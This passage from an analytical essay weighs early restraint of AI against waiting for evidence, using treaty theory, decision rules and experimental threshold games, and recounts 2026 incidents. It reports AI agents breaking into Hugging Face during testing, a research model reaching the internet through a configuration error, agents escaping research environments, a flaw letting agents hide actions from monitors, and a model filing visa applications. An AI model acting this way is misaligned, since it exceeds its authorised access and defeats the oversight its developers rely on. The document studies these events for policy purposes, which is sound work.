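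*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a different worry by describing triggers that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears to deceive its developers or pretends to share their aims. Models have since done such things in tests, and the industry didn't stop. These triggers may have been poor, since a deceptive answer from a weak model in a staged test does little harm, but people can call almost any trigger poor once it has fired. States could guard against this by allowing changes to a threshold only before a model comes near it.

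### Abilities that appear between tests

A model can also pass the threshold when nobody is looking. If a relevant ability doubles every $d$ months and evaluators test every $t$ months, it grows between tests by a factor of

$$2^{t/d}.$$

If a capability doubles every four months and is tested every six, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 between tests. The trigger would then have to be set at roughly a third of the dangerous level to be sure of firing in time. With a doubling time of three months, it would have to be set at a quarter. More frequent testing allows a smaller buffer between the trigger and the dangerous level. This makes the commitment safer, and also less burdensome for developers because it restricts fewer harmless models.

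This calculation assumes steady growth, which is least reliable for the specific abilities that matter most. Testing only before release would also miss many risks that arise during development and internal use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was still unreleased. Scholefield and colleagues propose testing models at intervals during training, and Amodei would require a new risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally.

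Some dangers don't suit triggers. Karnofsky excludes harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single result shows when to act. He also concedes that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought to test for.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic once had a commitment much like the one Karnofsky describes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy linked levels of ability to required safeguards, and the company promised to pause development or release if the safeguards weren't ready. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

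Anthropic's main argument was that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace of AI development, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that it could not meet the most demanding security requirements alone. It replaced the pledge with a promise to publish risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work.

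Karnofsky had anticipated the competition problem in 2024 and suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its commitment if somebody who ignored the rules came close to building a more capable model. With such a clause, everyone at least knows beforehand when the promise lapses. But somebody has to decide whether a rival is close and whether it is complying. If each company decides for itself, two companies that suspect each other can both abandon their commitments.

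The episode is strong evidence against relying on promises that one company makes alone. It is weaker evidence against a treaty, because Anthropic's stated reason was that its competitors were not bound, and a treaty would bind them. In November the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He described this and the other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic was evidently willing to slow down when it chose to, but a rival can't plan around a delay that Anthropic is free to cancel.

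States would face the same temptation. A sceptical government can easily sign a conditional treaty because it expects the trigger never to fire. If it does fire, the government may find its promise hard to keep, because it would have to hold back its most valuable technology over a result it considers inconclusive. Finke mentions proposals under which states would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. He assumes that no such system exists when the treaty begins. Without one, states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

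## Whether the evidence would arrive in time

A conditional treaty helps only if its trigger is met before the harm happens. Supporters of gathering evidence first also rely on timely warning, but without an agreed trigger. They expect to see a serious danger coming and to have time to respond. Supporters of early action expect the warning to come late or not at all. So people can agree on how dangerous later models will be and still disagree about what to do now.

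### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the basic argument for a different problem, whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a development that could not be undone and whose consequences would be better understood later. Preserving the land lets people decide whether to build after learning more. This flexibility has a value, called quasi-option value, which a comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

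Here is an invented example. A dam would earn 10 in its first period. After that it would either earn 60 (an 80% chance) or cost 100 because it had destroyed something irreplaceable (a 20% chance), and people will know which before the second period begins. Building now is worth, on average,

$$10 + 0.8 \times 60 - 0.2 \times 100 = 38.$$

Waiting gives up the first 10, but people then build only if the news is good, which is worth $0.8 \times 60 = 48$. It is better to wait, even though the dam looks profitable. If $X$ is the later payoff from building, unknown today, the quasi-option value is

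$$V = E[\max(X, 0)] - \max(E[X], 0).$$

The value of learning $X$ before choosing is the average payoff of choosing with that knowledge, minus the best average payoff of choosing without it. Here it is $48 - 28 = 20$, more than the 10 lost by waiting.

Publishing a model for download cannot be undone, because nobody can recall the copies. A model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to withdraw, so the argument for waiting for more evidence before release is weaker, unless the model could do permanent damage before anyone switched it off.

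Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone built the dam. That is only partly true of AI. During a halt, researchers could improve their theories and study existing models, but they couldn't observe how a stronger model behaves until somebody trained one. They would therefore learn less from a complete halt than the dam example suggests, and might learn more from slow, supervised development. Amodei's case for pacing AI instead of stopping it depends on this.

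### Restrictions can be hard to undo too

The same reasoning can also support waiting to impose a restriction. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studied pollution that builds up while scientists are still learning how harmful it is. A government may want lower emissions today in case the damage is permanent. But it may also want to spend less on pollution controls, because it can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Economists who later estimated these effects for climate policy disagreed about which was larger.

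If governments restricted AI, they couldn't recover the money spent on inspection agencies and systems for tracking chips, and people would go without the medicines and products that nobody developed in the meantime. A restriction can also outlive its purpose, because the agency that runs it and the companies it shelters from competition have reasons to defend it. Advice to keep options open therefore doesn't settle whether to restrain developers or wait. Extinction would be permanent, unlike a treaty, but a needless treaty that lasts for decades may be the more likely mistake.

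### Faster progress and slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this kind of reasoning to a technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but could also be misused. In the model, society learns about the risks over time, and the best path is to adopt the technology gradually, usually starting slowly and then speeding up.

Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. Faster improvement would then mean more damage if the technology proved dangerous, so there is more to gain from first finding out whether it is. This assumption about damage is plausible for cybersecurity, where the skill that repairs software also helps to break into it, but much less plausible for translation.

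They also find that companies adopt the technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does to others, and that a single rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough. The first finding complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because a hospital bears the consequences of many of its own mistakes, while a company whose agents attack strangers may not. But the model is about adoption, so it doesn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out before any customer had adopted them.

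*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes a way to learn about an algorithm's risks without full exposure to them. A regulator decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments. After the tests, the regulator approves or withdraws it. In their model this works better than taxing the harm, because developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator can't observe those beliefs. The scheme is sensible as long as the sandbox contains the algorithm, but several sandboxes failed to do this in the summer of 2026.

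### A rule for acting now

A simple rule shows where the positions part. Let $p$ be the chance that a danger is real, $H$ the harm it would do, and $c$ the cost of temporary restraint. Let $q$ be the chance that, if the danger is real, a clear warning comes early enough for people to prevent the harm. Restraint costs $c$ for certain. Without it, people suffer the harm only if the danger is real and the warning fails, so the expected loss is $p(1-q)H$. Restraint now is the better choice when

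$$c < p(1-q)H.$$

Suppose $p$ is 5%, $H$ is 1,000 and $c$ is 20. The right-hand side is then $50(1-q)$, which exceeds 20 when $q$ is below 60%. If two people agree about the danger, but one thinks a timely warning is 40% likely and the other thinks it is 80% likely, the first should favour restraint and the second should not.

Now add Kolstad's other irreversibility. Let $r$ be the chance that restraint becomes permanent if it turns out to be needless, at a further cost $K$. Restraint is needless with probability $1-p$, so the condition becomes

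$$c + (1-p)\,r K < p(1-q)H.$$

With $K = 100$ and $q = 20\%$, this becomes $20 + 95r < 40$, so restraint is worthwhile only if $r$ is below about 21%.

Rearranging the condition gives the smallest $p$ that justifies restraint:

$$p^* = \frac{c + rK}{(1-q)H + rK}.$$

| Chance of a timely warning ($q$) | $r = 0$ | $r = 20\%$ | $r = 50\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| 60% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 15.6% |
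| 90% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |

Two governments that both put the danger at 10% would make opposite choices if one were in the top row and the other in the bottom row. Within this range, disputes over $q$ and $r$ matter as much as disputes over $p$, but they stop mattering when $p$ is extreme. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration, who put the danger at 0.12%, expect a loss of only 1.2 even if no warning comes. Restraint means a loss of 20, so they would reject it in every case.

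The rule assumes that restraint always works. If it worked half the time, the expected benefit with $p = 5\%$ and $q = 20\%$ would fall from 40 to 20, no more than restraint costs. The rule also ignores the cost of responding to a warning, which could be higher than the cost of acting early if a dangerous model had already spread widely. Most importantly, it treats $q$ and $r$ as fixed. Better monitoring would raise $q$, and an expiry date would lower $r$. *Radical Optionality* makes roughly this case for building government capacity now, since laws tend to lag behind fast-moving technology.

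### Whether weaker models would show the danger

A timely warning requires that a weaker model shows the danger, that somebody notices and tells others, and that people act before a stronger model arrives. If each step has an 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, then

$$q = 0.8^3 \approx 51\%.$$

This is below the 60% in the example, so someone can be fairly optimistic about every step and still have reason to favour restraint.

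No study has established how often dangerous abilities appear first in a milder form. The best evidence for gradual warning comes from the summer of 2026, when people saw AI agents break into a real company, Hugging Face, before agents were able to do something much worse. The agents did little economic damage and left plenty of traces. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a German news report, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

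More capable agents may leave fewer traces. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the safety group Redwood Research, in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its own tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a harder route that a more capable agent could find.

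Some dangers are probably much more likely than others to give early warning. Cyberattacks are common and many fail, so defenders have a steady supply of near misses to study. Few people try to make biological weapons, and an outbreak could be the first clear sign that a model had helped someone make one. Researchers have already seen weaker models break rules, which gives some warning of loss of control. But a model that could hide such behaviour might look better behaved than its predecessors, and people could mistake this for progress.

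An early sign must also leave enough time to respond. If a model shows a dangerous ability at a quarter of the level that would cause a disaster, and the ability doubles every four months, people have eight months to act. In September 2026, Amodei warned that unless developers slowed down, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize the whole internet within six months to a year, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). This is one executive's forecast, but if he is right, any response that takes a year will come too late.

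### Who noticed, and who was told

Developers did not notice all of the 2026 incidents when they happened. Hardwareluxx reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic already had this evidence in its records but did not look for it until another company's accident prompted it to. OpenAI carried out a larger review of its models' activity, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

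Governments learned of some incidents even later. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that a model Anthropic was testing submitted one visa application through a public US government form in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October. Officials had not processed any of the applications, and the model had not compromised the department's systems. But a faster-moving danger could have grown considerably in the roughly five months between the first application and the disclosure.

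The European Commission has had a similar problem, although EU law obliges developers to report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report, adds that she still lacked a complete picture in November. Companies can't report what they don't know, so this step depends on their internal monitoring.

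### The companies' pauses

Companies acted fastest. On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

In September, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network security and resumed training on 1 October.

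This sequence supports both sides. OpenAI noticed a problem, paused, found further weaknesses and fixed them, which is how supporters of gathering evidence expect people to learn. But the September escape came after OpenAI had already paused and moved staff to safety work, so its response to the first warning did not prevent a second.

The pauses are also weak evidence that $r$ can be low, since OpenAI's restraint didn't become permanent. But a company can end its own pause whenever it likes, so this is little evidence about restrictions that many governments would have to agree to lift.

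### The governments' response

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the break-in on 21 July. The table counts days from then.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 2 | Only if it becomes law |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord | 70 | No |
| 9 October | A White House task force calls incident reporting mandatory | 80 | Officially, but with no stated penalty |
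| 14 October | News of EU requests for information | 85 | Perhaps, if the EU's AI Act covers the incidents |
| Mid-October | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | about 85 | Yes, to provide information |
| 1 December | No new federal law on frontier AI safety | 133 | – |

Companies that sign the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence agree to four layers of control: their own technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered officials to use for AI in general.) The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's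 chief executive.

The accord isn't legally enforceable, and it leaves the companies a lot of discretion. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could both comply while measuring different things, so a government couldn't easily compare their results. But the accord does give auditors a formal role, and it says its measures could later become law.

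Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) identifies its leader. The force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, more than six months after the break-in became public.

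The visa applications prompted the force's first action, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported that companies would have to disclose and remedy such incidents. The force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but it didn't say how the government would enforce it or what would happen to a company that didn't disclose an incident. Even so, the administration moved towards compulsion ten days after it endorsed self-policing in September, following an incident that did no apparent damage.

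Other authorities used powers they already had. The FTC used existing consumer protection law to ask for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before news of the FTC's request. In Europe, the Commission's powers to supervise developers of general-purpose models had taken effect only in August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported its first requests in October, and the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November.

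But rules written before an incident may not fit it. The AI Act largely exempts testing done before a product reaches the market, so specialists doubt that it covers these break-ins. A Commission official said it can apply if a model escapes its test and affects the EU market. When Hardwareluxx reported on the requests, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

The incident prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, but the bill has a similar gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to others. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model,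 so the bill could pass without giving the department clear power over a repeat of it. On 26 November the bill was still in committee.

Later proposals would begin oversight at an earlier stage of a model's development. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days for its review, or 60 with an extension, and a developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline. Even the extended review would be only four days longer than the eight weeks that novices spent in the laboratory in the 2025 biology trial. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would add audits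 of AI systems that help to build their successors.

### How much the warning caused

Some of this began before any of the incidents came to light. On 2 June, weeks before the break-in, Trump ordered agencies to set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring link that order to concern about the models' cyber capabilities. If they are right, the government was already responding somewhat to evidence of what models could do.

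Other events, including an election, mattered as well. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites people with knowledge of the talks who said that senators working on a bipartisan safety bill in September were responding largely to the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI itself asked for compulsory national rules that month, including independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before release. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, though many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills.

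A single sequence of events can't separate these causes or show how governments would respond to a warning event that killed people. They might pass a binding law within weeks, write the law badly, or both. The American response also came from an administration that opposes most regulation, and the Democrats who won both houses of Congress in November may act differently when they take control in January.

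The sequence gives some idea of how long different responses take. A company that wanted to stop could do so within weeks, and authorities with existing powers could demand answers within three months. More than four months were not enough for a new federal law, let alone a treaty. The chance of acting in time therefore depends on which response the danger requires. As a guess, that chance might be 90% if one company's pause is enough and 30% if the danger requires a binding limit on every developer. If the chances that a weaker model shows the danger and that somebody reports it are still 80% each, $q$ is about 58% when a pause is enough and 19% when a binding limit is needed.

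In the earlier example, both values are below the 60% at which waiting becomes the better choice, but 58% is close enough that a small change in any estimate would reverse the answer. The case for waiting is much weaker for dangers that no single company can stop. Agreeing on a response in advance could raise the 30%, if the rule covers the incident that occurs.

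## Whether states can agree while the science is unsettled

Rival governments could agree in advance on a binding limit only by settling its terms while scientists still dispute the danger. Some theory suggests they will fail, because states have little reason to restrain themselves when they don't know where a danger begins. But there is also theory suggesting that they should hurry, because states agree more easily before they know who will gain.

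### A danger point that nobody can locate

In a hypothetical case, ten states can each hold back from a dangerous activity. A state loses 1 point for each unit of restraint it contributes. If the total restraint falls short of a threshold, a disaster occurs and every state loses 20 points.

Suppose everyone knows that the threshold for averting a disaster is 100 units, and each of ten states gives 10. A state that gave nothing would save 10 but lose 20 in the resulting disaster, so it has no reason to break the agreement. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, a theoretical study of climate diplomacy, Barrett writes that in such cases nature itself enforces the agreement. But if no other state gives anything, a state has no reason to give either, because it would have to provide all 100 units alone to avoid losing 20. The states therefore have to coordinate, and talking may be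 enough for that.

Now suppose the threshold may lie anywhere from 60 to 140, with every value equally likely. Within that range, one more unit of restraint lowers the chance of disaster by 1/80. It costs its giver 1 and saves it only

$$\frac{20}{80} = 0.25.$$

Each state does better by giving less, whatever the others do, so nobody gives anything and the disaster is certain. Yet each unit given is worth 2.5 to the ten states together, and if each state gave 14, they would be sure of avoiding a loss of 20 each.

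Uncertainty about the size of the loss weakens an agreement much less than uncertainty about the threshold. If the threshold is known to be 100 but the loss could be anything from 10 to 30, a state that breaks the agreement still saves 10 and loses an average of 20.

In general, if the loss to each state is $X$ and the range of possible thresholds has width $W$, contributing one more unit saves a state $X/W$. An agreement to reach the top of the range is stable only if this saving is at least the cost of the unit, so here $W$ can be no more than 20. Research that narrowed the range from 60–140 to 80–120 would halve the uncertainty, but the agreement would still be unstable because a unit would save the state contributing it only 0.5, less than it costs.

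### Ten players and a spinning wheel

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested a version of this game on 400 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group fell short of the threshold, each player lost about €15. Players first made a nonbinding proposal for the group's target and a nonbinding pledge of their own, and then chose how much to contribute. Where the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel determined its value at the end.

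| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group total | Players who gave less than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 2% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 | 2% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | None of 10 | 77 | 82% |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | None of 10 | 80 | 75% |

Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than players who did, but gave about half as much. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest that they used proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute. In the two groups that failed with a known threshold, a single player had given far less than promised.

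The incentives were much like those in the worked game. The threshold lay between 100 and 200, and once the group's total was in that range, an expensive chip cost €1 and brought its buyer about €0.20 and the whole group €2. Many players gave their ten cheap chips, although the theory predicted that they would give nothing. These chips were still far too few to avoid the loss.

The follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how precisely players need to know the threshold. With these prices, theory puts the dividing line at a range of

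$$\frac{15}{1 - 0.05} \approx 15.8 \text{ chips}.$$

| Threshold (chips) | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. In the third and fourth rows, every group suffered the loss. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so the new evidence probably comes from the 300 players in the three middle rows.

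If states behave like these students, a great deal of research could fail to make an agreement any easier, and then a small further advance could make a large difference. People who want to gather evidence first therefore can't assume that each advance in the science brings a treaty a little closer.

Unlike students in a laboratory, governments negotiate for years, can punish one another, and aren't identical. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend adding a penalty, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In the worked game, a state that gives nothing when the others each give 14 saves 14 and adds 3.5 to its own expected loss. It gains 10.5 overall, so a trade penalty larger than that would make contributing the better choice. The trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose for AI would work roughly this way.

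### Not knowing who will gain

Uncertainty about who benefits can make agreement easier. In 1989 the political scientist Oran Young argued that states find it easier to create a regime when they can't tell how its rules will affect them. A state behind this "veil of uncertainty" has a reason to prefer rules it could live with in any position.

Suppose restraint costs two states 3 each and works only if both take part. One of them will gain 9 from it and the other 1. Before they know which, each expects

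$$\frac{9 + 1}{2} - 3 = 2,$$

so both sign. Once they know, one expects to come out 6 ahead and the other 2 behind, and the second refuses. The agreement would still benefit the two states by 4 in total, so the winner could pay the loser something between 2 and 6 to join. But such payments are hard to arrange between rivals, especially when the payment might help the other side's army.

In 1998, Seong-lin Na and Hyun Song Shin showed how scientific uncertainty could help countries agree on environmental treaties. In their model, three countries will benefit by different amounts from lower pollution. All three cooperate if they negotiate before learning which will benefit most, but some may stay out if they negotiate afterwards, so better science can leave the countries worse off.

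The veil makes states more willing to sign a treaty but doesn't ensure that they keep it. In the example, the state that turns out to gain 1 will want to withdraw once it finds out, and will stay only if leaving means a loss of more than 2. A treaty that states sign early for this reason therefore needs penalties or slow exit procedures, but these make the treaty harder to correct if the science behind it proves wrong.

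The two theories are compatible because they concern different unknowns. States should find it easier to agree if they learn where the danger begins, but harder if they learn who would lose from restraint. But a single set of test results could reveal both.

### How well the theories fit AI

Estimates of where AI becomes dangerous are much vaguer than the ranges in the experiments. Even proposals for the amount of computing power that should trigger oversight differ by a factor of 10,000. The players also knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. AI experts have no agreed odds, which probably makes cooperation even harder.

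However, the potential loss is also much larger, and whether an agreement is stable depends on both the loss and the uncertainty. If each state stood to lose 100 instead of 20 in a disaster, and the range were still 60 to 140, one more unit of restraint would save the state providing it 1.25 on average, more than the state gives up. An agreement to contribute 14 units each would then be stable. A government that expects an enormous loss has good reason to hold back even if it has little idea where the danger lies.

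But governments don't share that expectation. If the loss would be 1,000 and the chance that the danger is real is 20%, as the worried group estimated in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the expected loss is 200 and giving one more unit saves the contributor 2.5. With the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%, the expected loss is 1.2 and one more unit saves 0.015. The experiments found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but every player knew that the loss would be at least €10, and all had the same information about it. The experiments didn't test what happens when some players think there will be no loss at all.

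The number of states also matters. If the total loss of 200 fell on two states instead of ten, each would lose 100. One more unit would again save its giver 1.25, and an agreement to give 70 each would be stable. This is somewhat encouraging, since a few countries develop nearly all frontier AI. It is less encouraging if most of the harm would fall on countries with no frontier developers, because the leading states have little incentive to count losses abroad.

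In these games, one state's extra restraint can also make up for another's lack of it. That may not be true of loss of control, because one developer who builds an uncontrollable system could be enough. Suppose holding back costs each state 10, and everyone loses 20 if anybody goes ahead. A state should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all the others will. With one rival, it needs to be just over 50% confident in that rival. With nine who decide independently, it needs to be about 93% confident in each of them, since

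$$0.93^9 \approx 0.52.$$

For a danger like this, being able to check on rivals could matter more than knowing exactly where the threshold is.

The veil of uncertainty applies only partly to AI. No country would gain from a disaster that hit them all, so uncertainty about who would win matters mostly for the commercial and military advantages that restraint would put at risk. The United States currently leads, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports Trump's claim that the lead is a year or more. A leader that expects to stay ahead can be fairly sure that it would lose from a mutual limit.

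A leader doesn't have to be completely unsure of the outcome to sign, though. In the two-state example, let the state that would have won the race be the one that gains only 1 from restraint. A state that puts its own chance of winning at $w$ then expects

$$9(1-w) + 1 \times w - 3 = 6 - 8w,$$

which is above zero as long as $w$ is below 75%. It can think itself the favourite and still want the agreement.

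Agreement is harder when both states are confident of winning. If each puts its own chance of winning at 80%, each expects to lose 0.4 by signing, so both refuse, although they can't both be right. Neither sees a reason to pay the other to join. Agreement can therefore be harder to reach when states dispute who would win than when they know. Something like this may already be happening. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

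Conditional commitments could make some use of both theories. States would sign before they knew who would gain, and restrict AI only after tests had shown where a danger began. But the state that was ahead in AI when that happened would have the strongest reason to break its promise.

### What rivals know about each other

With or without an agreement, states and companies decide how much risk to take based partly on what they know about their rivals. In *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 model, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman concluded that more information can make a race more dangerous.

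In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, a number $s$ from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins. The winner's AI avoids a disaster with probability equal to the winner's $s$.

Suppose two teams each have a skill equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each values only a safe victory of its own. If neither knows its own skill or its rival's, both do best to choose a safety level of $s = 0.5$, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know both skills, the weaker team takes no precautions, and the stronger team sets $s$ equal to its lead in skill. That lead averages one third, so the chance of disaster averages 67%.

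The risk varies a good deal around that average. A team that finds it is only 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% chance of disaster to make sure of winning, but one that finds it is 0.8 ahead accepts only 20%. In the quarter of cases where the lead is more than 0.5, knowing its size makes the race safer. Using a later model, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also found that learning a rival is close encourages risk-taking, while learning that it is far ahead or far behind reduces the pressure to take risks.

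Teams also take more risks when they are more hostile to each other. Suppose a safe victory by the other side is worth $1-e$ to a team, so that at $e = 1$ the team values only its own victory. When both teams know everything, the leader's level of care is its lead divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80% when $e$ is 1 and 20% when $e$ is 0.25. Two states that could each tolerate the other's success would therefore take far fewer risks, even without any promises.

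If the United States and China are close in AI progress, these models suggest they have a reason to share safety methods and accident reports but to be careful about revealing how close they are. That caution is difficult in practice because developers publish their test scores, and inspectors checking a limit on training would learn a lot about each side's progress.

The models also assume that everyone understands how much danger each shortcut adds. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary would see no harm in dropping precautions, whatever it knew about its rival. Evidence about the risk could therefore make the race safer, even if learning about rivals had made it more dangerous.

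### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to 24 часа's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report, they discussed the technology's risks and global governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain with people.

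After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that it would hold a new dialogue with the United States on AI governance. Both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*.

Chinese and US officials met for talks on AI in the United States in September, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the meeting was part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. This gives the AI talks a working channel between senior officials, but disputes over tariffs or chips could also disrupt them.

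Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and keep competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

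Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries protested. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

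Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the US administration hasn't explained what would count as taking part. It could mean that a commander has to approve each strike, or only the operation as a whole.

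It is uncertain whether the follow-up took place. A Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, said both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* said the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the issue in Shenzhen.

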